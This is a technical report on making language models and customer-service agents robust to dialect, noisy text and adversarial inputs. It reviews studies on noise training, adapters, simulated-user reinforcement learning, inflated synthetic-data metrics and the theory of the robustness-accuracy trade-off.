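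Another way to simplify the search is to change the numbers a model uses to represent words, rather than the words themselves. These numbers can vary smoothly, so the slope of the loss can guide the search again. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) notes that this takes very little computation but that there is no simple way to turn the altered numbers back into text. A developer therefore can't read the variant to check what it means. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that researchers have attributed the limited success of such methods to the altered numbers being unlike those of any real text. Some later methods only allow numbers that lie between those of a word and its synonyms.

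Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, applied the idea to language models that answer general requests. They pushed the model's internal activations as far as possible from those for the original request while limiting the change in the loss on the correct answer, then trained the model on the result as if it were a paraphrase. This raised the worst-case score on Cao and colleagues' set of paraphrased requests by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. For comparison, Llama 2 70B had scored about 23 points lower on the worst wordings than on the originals, so most of that gap would probably remain.

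### More pre-training, with and without noise

Fine-tuning and adversarial training both require correct answers, but pre-training requires only text, because the model learns by predicting the next token. Developers can resume pre-training with noisy text in the hope that the model will cope better with unfamiliar spellings. Srivastava and Chiang tested this in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, using web text in German, Italian and Arabic.

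The experiment had six conditions. One was the original model, and another was the same model trained further on clean text. The other four each added one type of change: character noise, BPE dropout (which breaks words into unusual fragments), random token replacement or regular sound changes. Each trained model ran for 2,500 steps, or at most about 82 million tokens, and the results are averages over three runs.

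To test what the models had learned, Srivastava and Chiang froze them and trained simple classifiers on their internal representations, using only standard-language examples. They then tested the classifiers on dialects such as Bavarian, Neapolitan and Moroccan Arabic. People wrote the dialect text, but some of it consists of versions of standard sentences rather than natural dialect. The table shows average dialect scores out of 100. "Names" means finding the names of people, places and organisations.

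| Task | Original model | Clean text | BPE dropout | Token replacement | Character noise | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German intents | 61.1 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 71.2 | 67.4 |
| German slots | 14.7 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 18.7 | 16.9 |
| German names | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| Italian intents | 70.4 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| Italian slots | 18.1 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
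| Italian names | 51.6 | 54.5 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 51.6 |
| Arabic topics | 73.9 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Arabic sentiment | 54.5 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Arabic names | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 50.1 |
| Average gain | – | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

Of the 45 comparisons with the original model, 43 showed an improvement, and the average gain was 3.0 points. But nine of these comparisons were for models trained on clean text, which gained 2.8 points. That is about two-thirds of the gain from training with character noise, and the other three kinds of noise did no better on average than clean text. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on more German, Italian and Arabic text.

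Character noise made the clearest difference in German, where it raised scores by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 1.9 for clean text. In Arabic, noise raised scores by 3.6 points and clean text by 3.7. The German dialects in these datasets differ from the standard mainly in spelling, while the Arabic ones differ more in vocabulary and word forms. Llama's tokenizer also splits Arabic almost into single letters, so misspellings can't fragment the words much further. AAVE differs from standard English in grammar and phrasing as well as spelling, so the shop may gain less from character noise than the German result suggests.

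Srivastava and Chiang also found signs that noise and clean text work differently. With character noise, performance on a dialect improved more when the model's representations of its sentences moved closer to those of the standard versions. The correlation was 0.81, though it seems to rest on only 11 dialects. With clean text, the gains were linked more to how well the model predicted text, but that correlation was only 0.38.

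A smaller experiment with Qwen2-7B gives stronger evidence that noise itself helps. Further training on clean text lowered dialect scores on four of six tasks, while training with character noise raised the average by about 2.4 points. German intent accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5% with clean text and to 70.3% with noise. Qwen2's original training included much more multilingual text than Llama 2's, which may be why further training on clean text helped it less. However, each condition had only one run, and character noise slightly lowered the scores for finding names in both German and Arabic.

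On the standard languages, the trained Llama models scored an average of 0.79 points higher than the original. Accuracy on standard German intents, for instance, rose from 94.2% to 95.5% after training with either clean text or character noise. The exception was standard German slots, where the score fell from 30.8 to between 28.2 and 28.7 in all five trained conditions. Training with clean text lowered the score by nearly the same amount as training with noise, so the noise probably wasn't responsible.

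These tests show that a simple classifier can extract more correct information from the model's representations of dialect text. The model never wrote a reply, so the tests don't show whether it would hold a better conversation or issue the right refund.

### Artificial dialects for translation

DialUp tests a model's written output. For each language family, Bafna and colleagues took 100,000 sentences in a widely used language, such as Italian or Hindi, with their English translations. They changed the source sentences into artificial dialects, kept the English unchanged, and fine-tuned two translation models on the resulting pairs. The models then translated 49 related languages and dialects into English.

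The main measure was BLEU, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. The gains below are averages over six language families, for languages that the original model translated poorly (BLEU below 25).

| Training | M2M-100 | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original score) | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| Standard text | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Random changes to characters and words | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Artificial dialects | +4.1 | +3.2 |

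More standard text hardly helped, unlike in Srivastava and Chiang's experiment, so most of the gain must come from the artificial dialects. Random changes didn't help either. One reason may be that DialUp's random condition also replaced whole words with unrelated ones without changing the English translation. Translation also depends on the meaning of each word, whereas a classifier can often identify an intent from one or two familiar words.

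The largest gain was for languages related to Italian, where M2M-100's average score rose from 9.6 to 21.1. The original model left the Ligurian phrase "da redue a mortalitæ do Ebola" untranslated, while the trained model translated it as "to reduce Ebola mortality". Arabic dialects gained only about 1 point. Bafna and colleagues suggest that Arabic spelling often hides differences in pronunciation, and their Arabic test sentences were also very close to the standard language. Languages the models already translated well gained little or got worse. Bafna and colleagues warn that some translations may still be unusable even where scores rose a lot.

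They also tried changing the input instead of the model. Replacing a dialect's function words with standard ones before translation raised M2M-100's average by 4.3 points, while replacing only content words raised it by 0.5. Combining the function-word replacement with training on artificial dialects raised it by 6.1 points. The shop could try the same with AAVE, but a mistaken replacement could change what the customer is asking for. Replacements also often made translations worse for languages the model already handled well.

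### Small adapters for one dialect

A developer can keep the original parameters fixed and train a small add-on, called an adapter. LoRA, a common version, replaces a large table of parameters W with W + BA and trains only the much smaller tables B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Srivastava and Chiang used LoRA for their continued pre-training, which took about 30 hours per run on a single graphics processor.

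Developers can also train an adapter for a single dialect. Srivastava and Chiang review adapters that encourage a model to represent dialect and standard sentences similarly, and more recent LoRA adapters trained on dialect data. These methods usually need text or other resources from the target dialect, which developers often lack.

The shop could switch on an AAVE adapter only for messages that its software identifies as AAVE. This would protect customers who write standard English, provided the software identifies the dialect correctly. It could easily miss a short message with a single AAVE feature, and that customer would then get the model without the adapter.

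### Practising with simulated users

Reinforcement learning can train an agent on whole conversations, without anyone having to write the correct replies. If c is a task, τ is a conversation and R is the reward at the end, the aim is

max over θ of E[R(c, τ)], where the agent with parameters θ and the simulated user produce τ together

The simulator and the grader therefore both shape what the agent learns. In a widely used method called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a score, called its advantage:

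advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the agent tries the boots refund eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the replies in successful conversations more likely and those in failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from the task.

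Bao and colleagues found no clear benefit from training agents with difficult customers using standard GRPO. They trained agents with either clear or damaged customer replies and tested each agent with both. These are the success rates for the larger of their two models, where each sentence in a damaged reply had a 40% chance of being lost.

| Training | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, damaged | Bookings, clear | Bookings, damaged |
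|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Clear replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Damaged replies | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with damaged replies gave no real advantage, even when the test replies were also damaged. This may be partly because GRPO gives all of the agent's replies in a conversation the same credit. If the agent asks a good question but the attempt fails because the answer is lost, training discourages the question along with everything else the agent did.

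Bao and colleagues therefore had the agent keep a hidden note of what the task required and what was still missing. Their method compares replies from different conversations that had reached the same situation, so it can give a useful question its own credit. With damaged replies, the agent succeeded on 81.5% of the booking tasks, compared with 74.8% for GRPO. This 6.7-point difference is only slightly larger than the 6.1-point spread between three runs of a single set-up. They tested their agents only with simulated customers.

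In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a user simulator on human conversations, including people's own accounts of why they wrote each message, and on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as revising a requirement partway through. They then compared agents trained with this simulator and agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. When nine other simulators played the user, the agents trained with the new simulator averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the others, and did better with all nine. This is evidence that the agents didn't merely adapt to one simulator, but the tests didn't include people, and the nine simulators may share some unrealistic behaviour. Phan and colleagues raised the average to 31.1 by having a coaching model turn the simulated user's private thoughts into advice on each reply.

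Other researchers did test their trained models with people:

- For *UserRL* (2025), five PhD students took the user's place in two guessing games. The models tended to score higher with the students than with simulated users, partly because the students sometimes gave hints.
- For *CollabLLM* (2025), 201 crowd workers wrote documents with an assistant's help. Its training reward estimates how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation by simulating possible continuations. A question that delays the answer but prevents a misunderstanding can therefore earn a high reward.
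- *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The agent learned from successful customer-service conversations, some of them with simulated customers who were terse, sceptical or slow to give details. In 239 chats with 36 people, it succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only on the usual cooperative customers.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the user simulator. Training with a general model instructed to play the user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same simulator tested it. But in writing tasks with 283 participants, people preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained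 with a simulator based on real users' messages 58.1% of the time.

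## Whether reported error reductions hold on real inputs

Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a simulator, and it improved with that simulator but not with people. Tests made of single messages carry the same risk. If one program generates both the training and test messages, a good result may only mean that the model has learned to handle that program's output.

Suppose the shop's dialect converter produces some features of AAVE but not others. The shop trains its agent on converted messages and then tests it on real messages from AAVE-speaking customers.

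| Customers' messages | Share | Failures before training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only features the converter can produce | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| At least one other feature | 60% | 20% | 18% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 12.4% |

A test set made with the converter contains only messages like those in the top row, so failures on it would fall by 80%, while failures for customers would fall by 38%. Generating new messages for the retest doesn't solve this, because they come from the same converter and lack the same features.

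*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026), an analysis of when generated data is suitable, describes the problem as circular. A hospital might add generated records to its training data and see its model improve on its own patients, but the improvement could disappear or reverse in a clinic with different patients. The hospital can find out only by testing on data from that clinic, and developers often generate data because they lack real data of this kind. But testing takes far fewer examples than training, so a developer with too little real data to train a model may still have enough to test one.

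### A Korean dialect experiment

Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, had enough real data for both. Large collections of recorded conversation exist for five Korean regions, but their licence forbids sharing them, so it would be useful to know how well generated text can replace them. Han's generator replaces words and word endings in standard Korean sentences with regional ones, called markers, which Han extracted from recordings that were not part of the test.

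The test has 1,000 real items, 200 from each region, and three tasks. The model has to rewrite a dialect sentence in standard Korean, name the region a sentence comes from, and rewrite a standard sentence in a given region's dialect. For the two rewriting tasks, a score called chrF measures from 0 to 100 how closely the short character sequences in the model's sentence match those in the human version.

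Han trained one copy of a model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 8,600 real examples and another on 26,600 generated ones. The share of the real data's benefit that the generated data provided is called recovery:

recovery = (synthetic-trained score − base score) / (real-trained score − base score)

where the base score is that of the model before either kind of training. For understanding dialect,

(69.45 − 50.69) / (80.14 − 50.69) = 18.76 / 29.45 = 63.7%

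| Measure | Base | Generated data | Real data | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding dialect, chrF | 50.69 | 69.45 | 80.14 | 63.7% |
| Understanding dialect, exact matches | 2.2% | 11.6% | 24.7% | 41.8% |
| Naming the region | 24.7% | 74.6% | 79.4% | 91.2% |
| Writing dialect, chrF against speakers' sentences | 45.19 | 58.97 | 64.21 | 72.4% |
| Writing dialect, amount of regional markers | 0.0337 | 0.1329 | 0.1412 | 92.3% |
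| Writing dialect, markers match the target region | 0.1025 | 0.6879 | 0.5934 | 119.3% |

On most measures, the generated data fell well short of the real data, despite being three times as large. With 8,600 generated examples, recovery was 71.3% for naming the region and 64.2% for understanding dialect. The extra examples and the longer training that came with them therefore helped only with naming the region.

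The bottom row oddly suggests that generated text teaches a region's dialect better than the speech of people who live there. The scores in that row and the one above it come from a program that looks for regional markers on a list. Han found that the generator could produce every form on this list, so the model had trained on the same words that earned points. For the Gangwon region, the generator could produce 10,020 forms, including all 8,802 on the list. When Han compared the same model's sentences with what speakers had said, recovery was 72.4%.

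To test this explanation, Han withheld a fifth of the markers from the generator, made a new training set of 8,600 examples, and scored the marker measures on the withheld fifth alone. These are the recovery rates:

| Measure | Generator had all markers | Generator lacked a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of markers, withheld fifth only | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Markers match the target region, withheld fifth only | 101.9% | 25.6% |
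| Understanding dialect | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Naming the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Writing dialect, against speakers' sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

We would expect a model to rarely use regional words that were missing from its training. The other three measures are more informative. They didn't fall, and their small increases are no larger than the differences Han found between two otherwise identical training runs. The marker score can therefore drop by 84 points while the model understands and writes dialect as well as before, which makes a high marker score poor evidence of either ability.

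Han also kept the written sentences of the model trained on 26,600 examples fixed and changed only the scorer's list, varying the overlap

coverage = (listed words the generator can produce) / (all listed words)

Median recovery was −55% with no overlap, 33% with half and 85% with complete overlap. A negative value means the trained model used fewer of the listed words than the base model. The figure for no overlap is imprecise, ranging from −191% to 10% across 200 lists, because even the model trained on real data used those words only slightly more than the base model, and recovery is calculated by dividing by that difference. But the gap between no overlap and complete overlap is too large for the choice of words to explain.

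The study has one author and covers one language and one base model, and no human evaluated the models' sentences. The main comparison uses a single training run per condition, and the two training sets shared only about two-thirds of their source sentences. Scoring a sentence against one speaker's version also penalizes other wordings that are just as good.

The test items came from the same collections as the real training data, which favours the model trained on that data. Han also tried both models on six sentences from outside the collections. The model trained on real speech returned the same sentence every time when asked to put a formal customer-service sentence into each of the five dialects. Six sentences are too few to support a conclusion, but recordings of casual conversation may not be ideal training data for a shop.

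The shop's agent needs to understand dialect but not write it, and its grader checks refunds instead of counting words, so the most relevant result is the 63.7% for understanding, which Han measured on real sentences. The shop could still repeat the mistake behind the marker score if it tests its agent only on messages from the generator that produced the training data.

### Questions that speakers had corrected

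Ziems and colleagues provide a comparison for English. They trained two small models from before 2020, BERT and RoBERTa, to answer the CoQA questions about short passages. Some copies learned from standard questions and others from questions converted with the Multi-VALUE rules. The researchers then tested the models on converted questions and on the sets that native speakers had corrected. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how far the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct one. These are the results for Indian English:

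| Model | Test questions | Trained on standard English | Trained on converted Indian English | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Converted | 70.8 | 75.1 | 4.3 |
| BERT | Corrected by speakers | 72.3 | 75.1 | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa | Converted | 76.1 | 80.3 | 4.2 |
| RoBERTa | Corrected by speakers | 77.7 | 80.5 | 2.8 |

About two-thirds of the gain held on the corrected questions. Scores after training were almost the same on both sets, but scores before training were lower on the converted questions, which therefore overstated the original problem. Ziems and colleagues suggest that their rules put more dialect features into a question than some speakers would. The converter's mistakes may also have contributed, since a model can learn to handle constructions that no speaker uses, which would raise its score only on the converted set.

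RoBERTa trained on standard questions scored 81.8 on standard English and 81.6 on the corrected Chicano English questions, so there was little gap to close. Training on converted Chicano English questions as well left the second score at 81.6.

The corrected questions still depend on the converter, because speakers had no reason to add features that its rules lack. If the set includes every question they accepted, about 85% of the altered Indian English questions are the converter's output word for word. The experiment therefore shows how much of the gain remains after people remove the converter's errors. That share could well be lower than two-thirds on messages that speakers wrote themselves.

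Training on one dialect and testing on another gives some idea of how a model handles features missing from its training data. RoBERTa trained on converted AAVE gained 4.5 points on converted AAVE and 3.5 on converted Indian English, but only 0.4 on converted Singapore English, from 68.8 to 69.2. Training on converted Singapore English instead raised the 68.8 to 80.2, while training on converted Indian English lowered it to 67.2. Training on one set of grammatical features thus helps with another only if the two have enough in common, and a customer whose AAVE differs from the converter's may benefit little.

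### The dispute over adversarially collected data

People who write questions to fool a model aren't limited to a converter's list of features. Researchers hoped that training on such questions would make models more reliable in general. Three studies from 2021, all using small models of that time, reached different conclusions about whether it does.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues paid 741 workers to write questions about the opening lines of Wikipedia articles and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each worker either to write ordinary questions or to try to fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, for a bonus of 15 cents per success. They then trained models on each group's questions, using equal numbers of questions from the same passages.

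The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on three earlier adversarial test sets and on a public competition's 12 question sets, which cover subjects from biomedicine to news.

| Training questions | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, varied tests | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, varied tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
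| Only questions that fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |

Training on adversarial questions made RoBERTa much better on adversarial tests and somewhat worse on the varied test sets. BERT improved little or not at all on the adversarial tests, and its performance on the varied sets fell more than RoBERTa's. Of the 12 varied sets, RoBERTa clearly improved only on DROP, which was itself adversarial.

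Most of the drop in BERT's scores came from training only on the questions that had fooled it. Its average on the varied tests was 3 points lower with the random sample than with ordinary questions, and another 6.8 points lower with only the questions that had fooled it. This was partly because the selection changed the mix of questions. Among 1,130 ordinary questions set aside for checking, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 among the questions that had fooled BERT. The model was probably already good at dates, so workers seeking a bonus asked about other things, and the new model got less practice with dates.

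Wrong answer keys may be another reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a question with a wrong key usually counts as fooling the model. Selecting the questions that fooled the model therefore raises the share with wrong keys, just as it raises the share of broken variants in a test.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that a single round of collection was too short, so in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* they ran 20 rounds on natural language inference, the task in Adversarial NLI. Workers wrote 550 statements per round about the same ten passages. They saw no model in one condition, tried to fool a fixed model in another, and tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round in the third.

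Researchers wrote the test's roughly 980 statements without trying them on a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the last condition was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies error rates of 15.6% and about 21%. People were right 93.2% of the time. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, it was right 83.1% of the time with ordinary data and 85.8% with adversarial data, a 16% reduction in errors.

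But the test statements were about the ten passages used in training. On two established test sets with other texts, all the trained models did about as well as the starting model. Twenty rounds of adversarial questions about the shop's returns policy might therefore help with new questions about returns but not with questions about delivery.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither found a general benefit on unrelated texts, and they differ in ways that would favour Wallace and colleagues' method on its own test. In that study, several workers checked every statement, and the training data included statements that hadn't fooled the model. Retraining the model also stopped workers from using the same trick throughout. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but after enough rounds, fewer of them helped the model more than a larger number of ordinary ones.

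In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and colleagues trained a generator on questions that people had written to fool models, together with some ordinary ones. The generator then wrote about 315,000 more, and six question-answering models answered each one. If at least five agreed with the generator's answer, the researchers kept the question unchanged. If the models agreed on another answer, the researchers used that instead. They discarded questions on which no two models agreed.

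They then asked people to write questions that would fool the resulting models. They randomly assigned each worker to one of four versions of RoBERTa, without revealing which. A question that fooled the model earned a 50-cent bonus on top of 20 cents. An expert checked every apparent failure.

| Training data | Questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 20.7% |
| Ordinary and human-written adversarial | 17.6% |
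| The same, plus 315,000 generated | 8.8% |
| The same, plus a further 1.5 million generated | 12.3% |

Training on generated questions halved the rate at which people fooled the model, from 17.6% to 8.8%. This is stronger evidence than a score on more generated questions, because people could ask whatever they liked. The version with the most training data was easier to fool than the one with less, although the two scored almost identically on fixed adversarial tests. Different workers tested each version, which may explain some of the difference, but the result also shows that a fixed test may reveal little about how a model handles new questions.

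The generated questions also improved results on nine of the 12 varied sets that Kaushik and colleagues had used, most likely because Bartolo and colleagues added them to about 88,000 ordinary questions instead of replacing the ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues saw a weaker version of this effect. When they added adversarial questions to an existing set of 23,100, the models did comparatively well on more of the varied tests.

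None of the four versions was trained on a matching number of ordinary generated questions, so the improvement may be partly due to the amount of training rather than its adversarial content. The amount of training accounted for much of the gain in Srivastava and Chiang's dialect experiment. The 8.8% failure rate was measured with people paid to cause failures, so it is a poor guide to how often the model would fail someone who simply wanted an answer.

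Later work with agents comes closer to ordinary use, but the evidence is weak. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, an agent trained with difficult simulated customers failed about 10% less often with people than one trained only with cooperative customers. If the chats were split evenly between the two agents, the difference of 6.9 points is only slightly more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

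### A company's claim of 90% fewer hallucinations

Companies that test with simulated customers also report large improvements, usually with little detail. When Salesforce announced its simulation environment eVerse, it said that healthcare billing agents covered up to 88% of routine and complex tasks in preliminary evaluations. It compared this with industry data showing that agents can fully handle only 60–70% of inquiries. The announcement doesn't describe the test or give the number of cases, and a general industry figure can't replace the same agents' results before training as a baseline.

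DoorDash, a US delivery company, has published much more about its support chatbot, which sometimes misread a data field or offered customers a policy that didn't exist. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) suspected that the chatbot was receiving too much raw data, so they gave it a structured summary of each case instead. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* reports that this reduced hallucinations in simulations by 90% and that the result carried over into production.

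Parts of the method are sound. The team built its test scenarios from conversations in which the chatbot had failed, then ran the old version on them in the simulator to get a baseline. Without that baseline, the new version would have looked better even if it was no different, because some of the original failures were due to chance and wouldn't have happened again. A language model graded the conversations, and the team adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched human labels closely enough.

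But a relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting failure rate and the number of cases. Warne and colleagues plot the pass rate as it rose over time, but their text doesn't state either figure for the 90% reduction. If the team ran 200 conversations with each version, a fall from 100 failures to 10 and a fall from 10 to 1 would both be 90% reductions. In the first case, the true reduction would probably be between about 80% and 95%, while in the second it could be anywhere from roughly 25% to 99%. Even an exact figure would apply to scenarios chosen because the chatbot had failed in them, and most customers' conversations are presumably easier.

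The team also tried dozens of designs against its tests. When developers pick the best of many attempts, part of the winner's lead is usually luck or a good fit to those particular scenarios, so the winner tends to do less well on new ones. A trial with real customers would correct for this, and DoorDash does run A/B tests, which give some customers the old version and others the new one. Warne and colleagues say that production results agreed with the simulations, but they give no hallucination rate for real conversations, so readers can't tell whether hallucinations also fell by 90% for customers.

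In a later post, *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, Gong and Bamba (2026) compared 302 simulated conversations about order status with 175 real ones from production. The chatbot transferred 46% of the simulated conversations and 44% of the real ones to a human. They conclude that the simulated conversations were representative.

The match is encouraging but less precise than it looks. With samples of this size, the simulated rate could be anywhere from about 7 points below the true production rate to 11 points above it. Errors on simple and difficult problems could also cancel each other out. The comparison covers one feature of one version of the chatbot, so it doesn't test whether an improvement in simulation leads to an equal improvement for customers. It also concerns escalations, not hallucinations. Gong and Bamba repeat the 90% figure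 for hallucinations, but only for simulations.

In describing its separate ordering assistant, DoorDash recommends scoring real and simulated sessions with the same rubric and judge model. This makes the results comparable and would let the company publish the missing production figure. But if a new version of the chatbot phrases its mistakes in a way that the shared judge misses, the measured hallucination rate will fall in both simulation and production while customers continue to hear about policies that don't exist. People would have to read a sample of the real conversations to notice.

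## The cost of robustness on ordinary inputs

A repair that helps real customers who write in dialect can still make the agent worse for customers it already served well. Theoretical work from 2018 and 2019 suggested that some such loss is unavoidable. Later work traced much of it to causes that developers can address, and some experiments with text found no loss.

### One reliable clue and many weak ones

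Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a two-class task in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. One feature, which is either +1 or −1, indicates the right class 95% of the time. Many other features each predict the class only slightly better than chance, but their average is almost always right.

Suppose there are 900 independent weak features. Each averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so the sign of a single feature indicates the right class only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 0.033, so its sign indicates the right class 99.9% of the time. A model trained for ordinary accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

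Suppose a perturbation can move every feature by up to 0.2. The reliable feature keeps its sign, but the average of the weak ones moves from +0.1 to −0.1, the value it would have for the other class. A model that relies on this average is then right only 0.1% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible model. If the reliable feature is right with probability p, and the model's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

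robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

Counting 1,000 inputs shows where the limit comes from when p is 95% and ordinary accuracy is 99%:

1. The reliable feature is right for 950 inputs and wrong for 50.
2. The model makes at most 10 mistakes, so it gets at most 20% of those 50 inputs wrong.
3. After the perturbation, the 950 inputs have a reliable feature that points to the right class and weak features that point to the wrong one. They look exactly like inputs from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong.
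4. The model can get these perturbed inputs right only as often as it gets their lookalikes wrong, which is at most 20% of the time. That makes 190 correct answers.
5. The other 50 perturbed inputs look like typical members of the other class. A model that has used up its 10 mistakes gets all of them wrong.

Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%. A model that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% on both measures, so robustness lowers its ordinary accuracy by about 5 points, however much training data there is.

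For the shop's agent, the reliable clue might be the sentence that states the request, and the weak clues might be hundreds of habits of spelling and phrasing that happen to accompany refund requests. A customer who writes in AAVE changes many of these habits at once. But the theorem covers the worst case, in which the perturbation pushes every weak clue towards the wrong answer. A change of dialect would do that only by coincidence, so the average loss from dialect could be much smaller.

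### Errors near the decision boundary

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts. This error is the share of inputs for which the model fails on the original or at least one allowed perturbation.

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary, where its answer changes, for an allowed perturbation to push them across. If the shop's agent fails on 6 of 100 original requests and on at least one variant of another 14, the boundary error is 14% and the robust error is 6% + 14% = 20%. The boundary error equals the worst-case robustness gap if each original counts as one of its own variants.

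Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output with parameters θ, y is the correct answer, L is the loss and S(x) is the set of allowed perturbations. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. The second penalizes differences between the model's answers to the original input and to its worst variant, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Standard adversarial training has no such weight because it minimizes only the loss on the worst variant.

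The second term doesn't use the correct answer, so it works like an invariance test. Developers can calculate it on unlabelled messages, but it doesn't penalize an agent that gives the same wrong answer to "refund" and "refnd".

Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

| β | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
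| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4. Increasing it to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered ordinary accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, an easier task, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy by just 0.25 points.

### When the right answer stays the same

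Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a line divided into narrow strips that alternate between two classes. A perturbation can move any input into the next strip, so the model with no ordinary errors has a robust error of 100%. A model that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures.

But moving an input into the next strip changes its correct answer. In the shop, this would be like changing "I haven't worn them" to "I have worn them" and still requiring a refund. An agent that learned to ignore the difference would give refunds to customers who had worn their boots. Tsipras and colleagues' task has a similar problem, because the perturbed inputs are indistinguishable from ordinary inputs of the other class.

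Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that perturbations are usually too small to change a person's answer. A clerk understands both "refund" and "refnd", so it must be possible to handle both correctly. If training on valid variants still lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, the model may be too small to represent the right rule or have too little data to learn it. Raghunathan and colleagues consider limited data the better explanation, because large neural networks have enough capacity to memorize even random labels.

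They use a small example to show how a correctly labelled variant can do harm. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of three features, with weights 4, 0 and 4. The only training example has the features (0, 0, 1), so its answer is 4. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learning method picks the smallest, which are 0, 0 and 4.

If we add a variant with the features (1, 1, 0), whose answer is also 4, the smallest weights that fit both examples are 2, 2 and 4. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second away from it. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 16 (4² × 1) to 44 (2² × 1 + 2² × 10). With enough varied examples, the method would find all three true weights and the error would disappear.

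In experiments on CIFAR-10 by Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend, most clearly on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when data were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. Both trends could be parts of one curve, as in a theoretical study cited by Raghunathan and colleagues, where the loss of accuracy first grows with more data and then falls to zero.

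Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary model labels a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and a new model learns to match those labels and to keep its answers stable under perturbation. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, plus 500,000 unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
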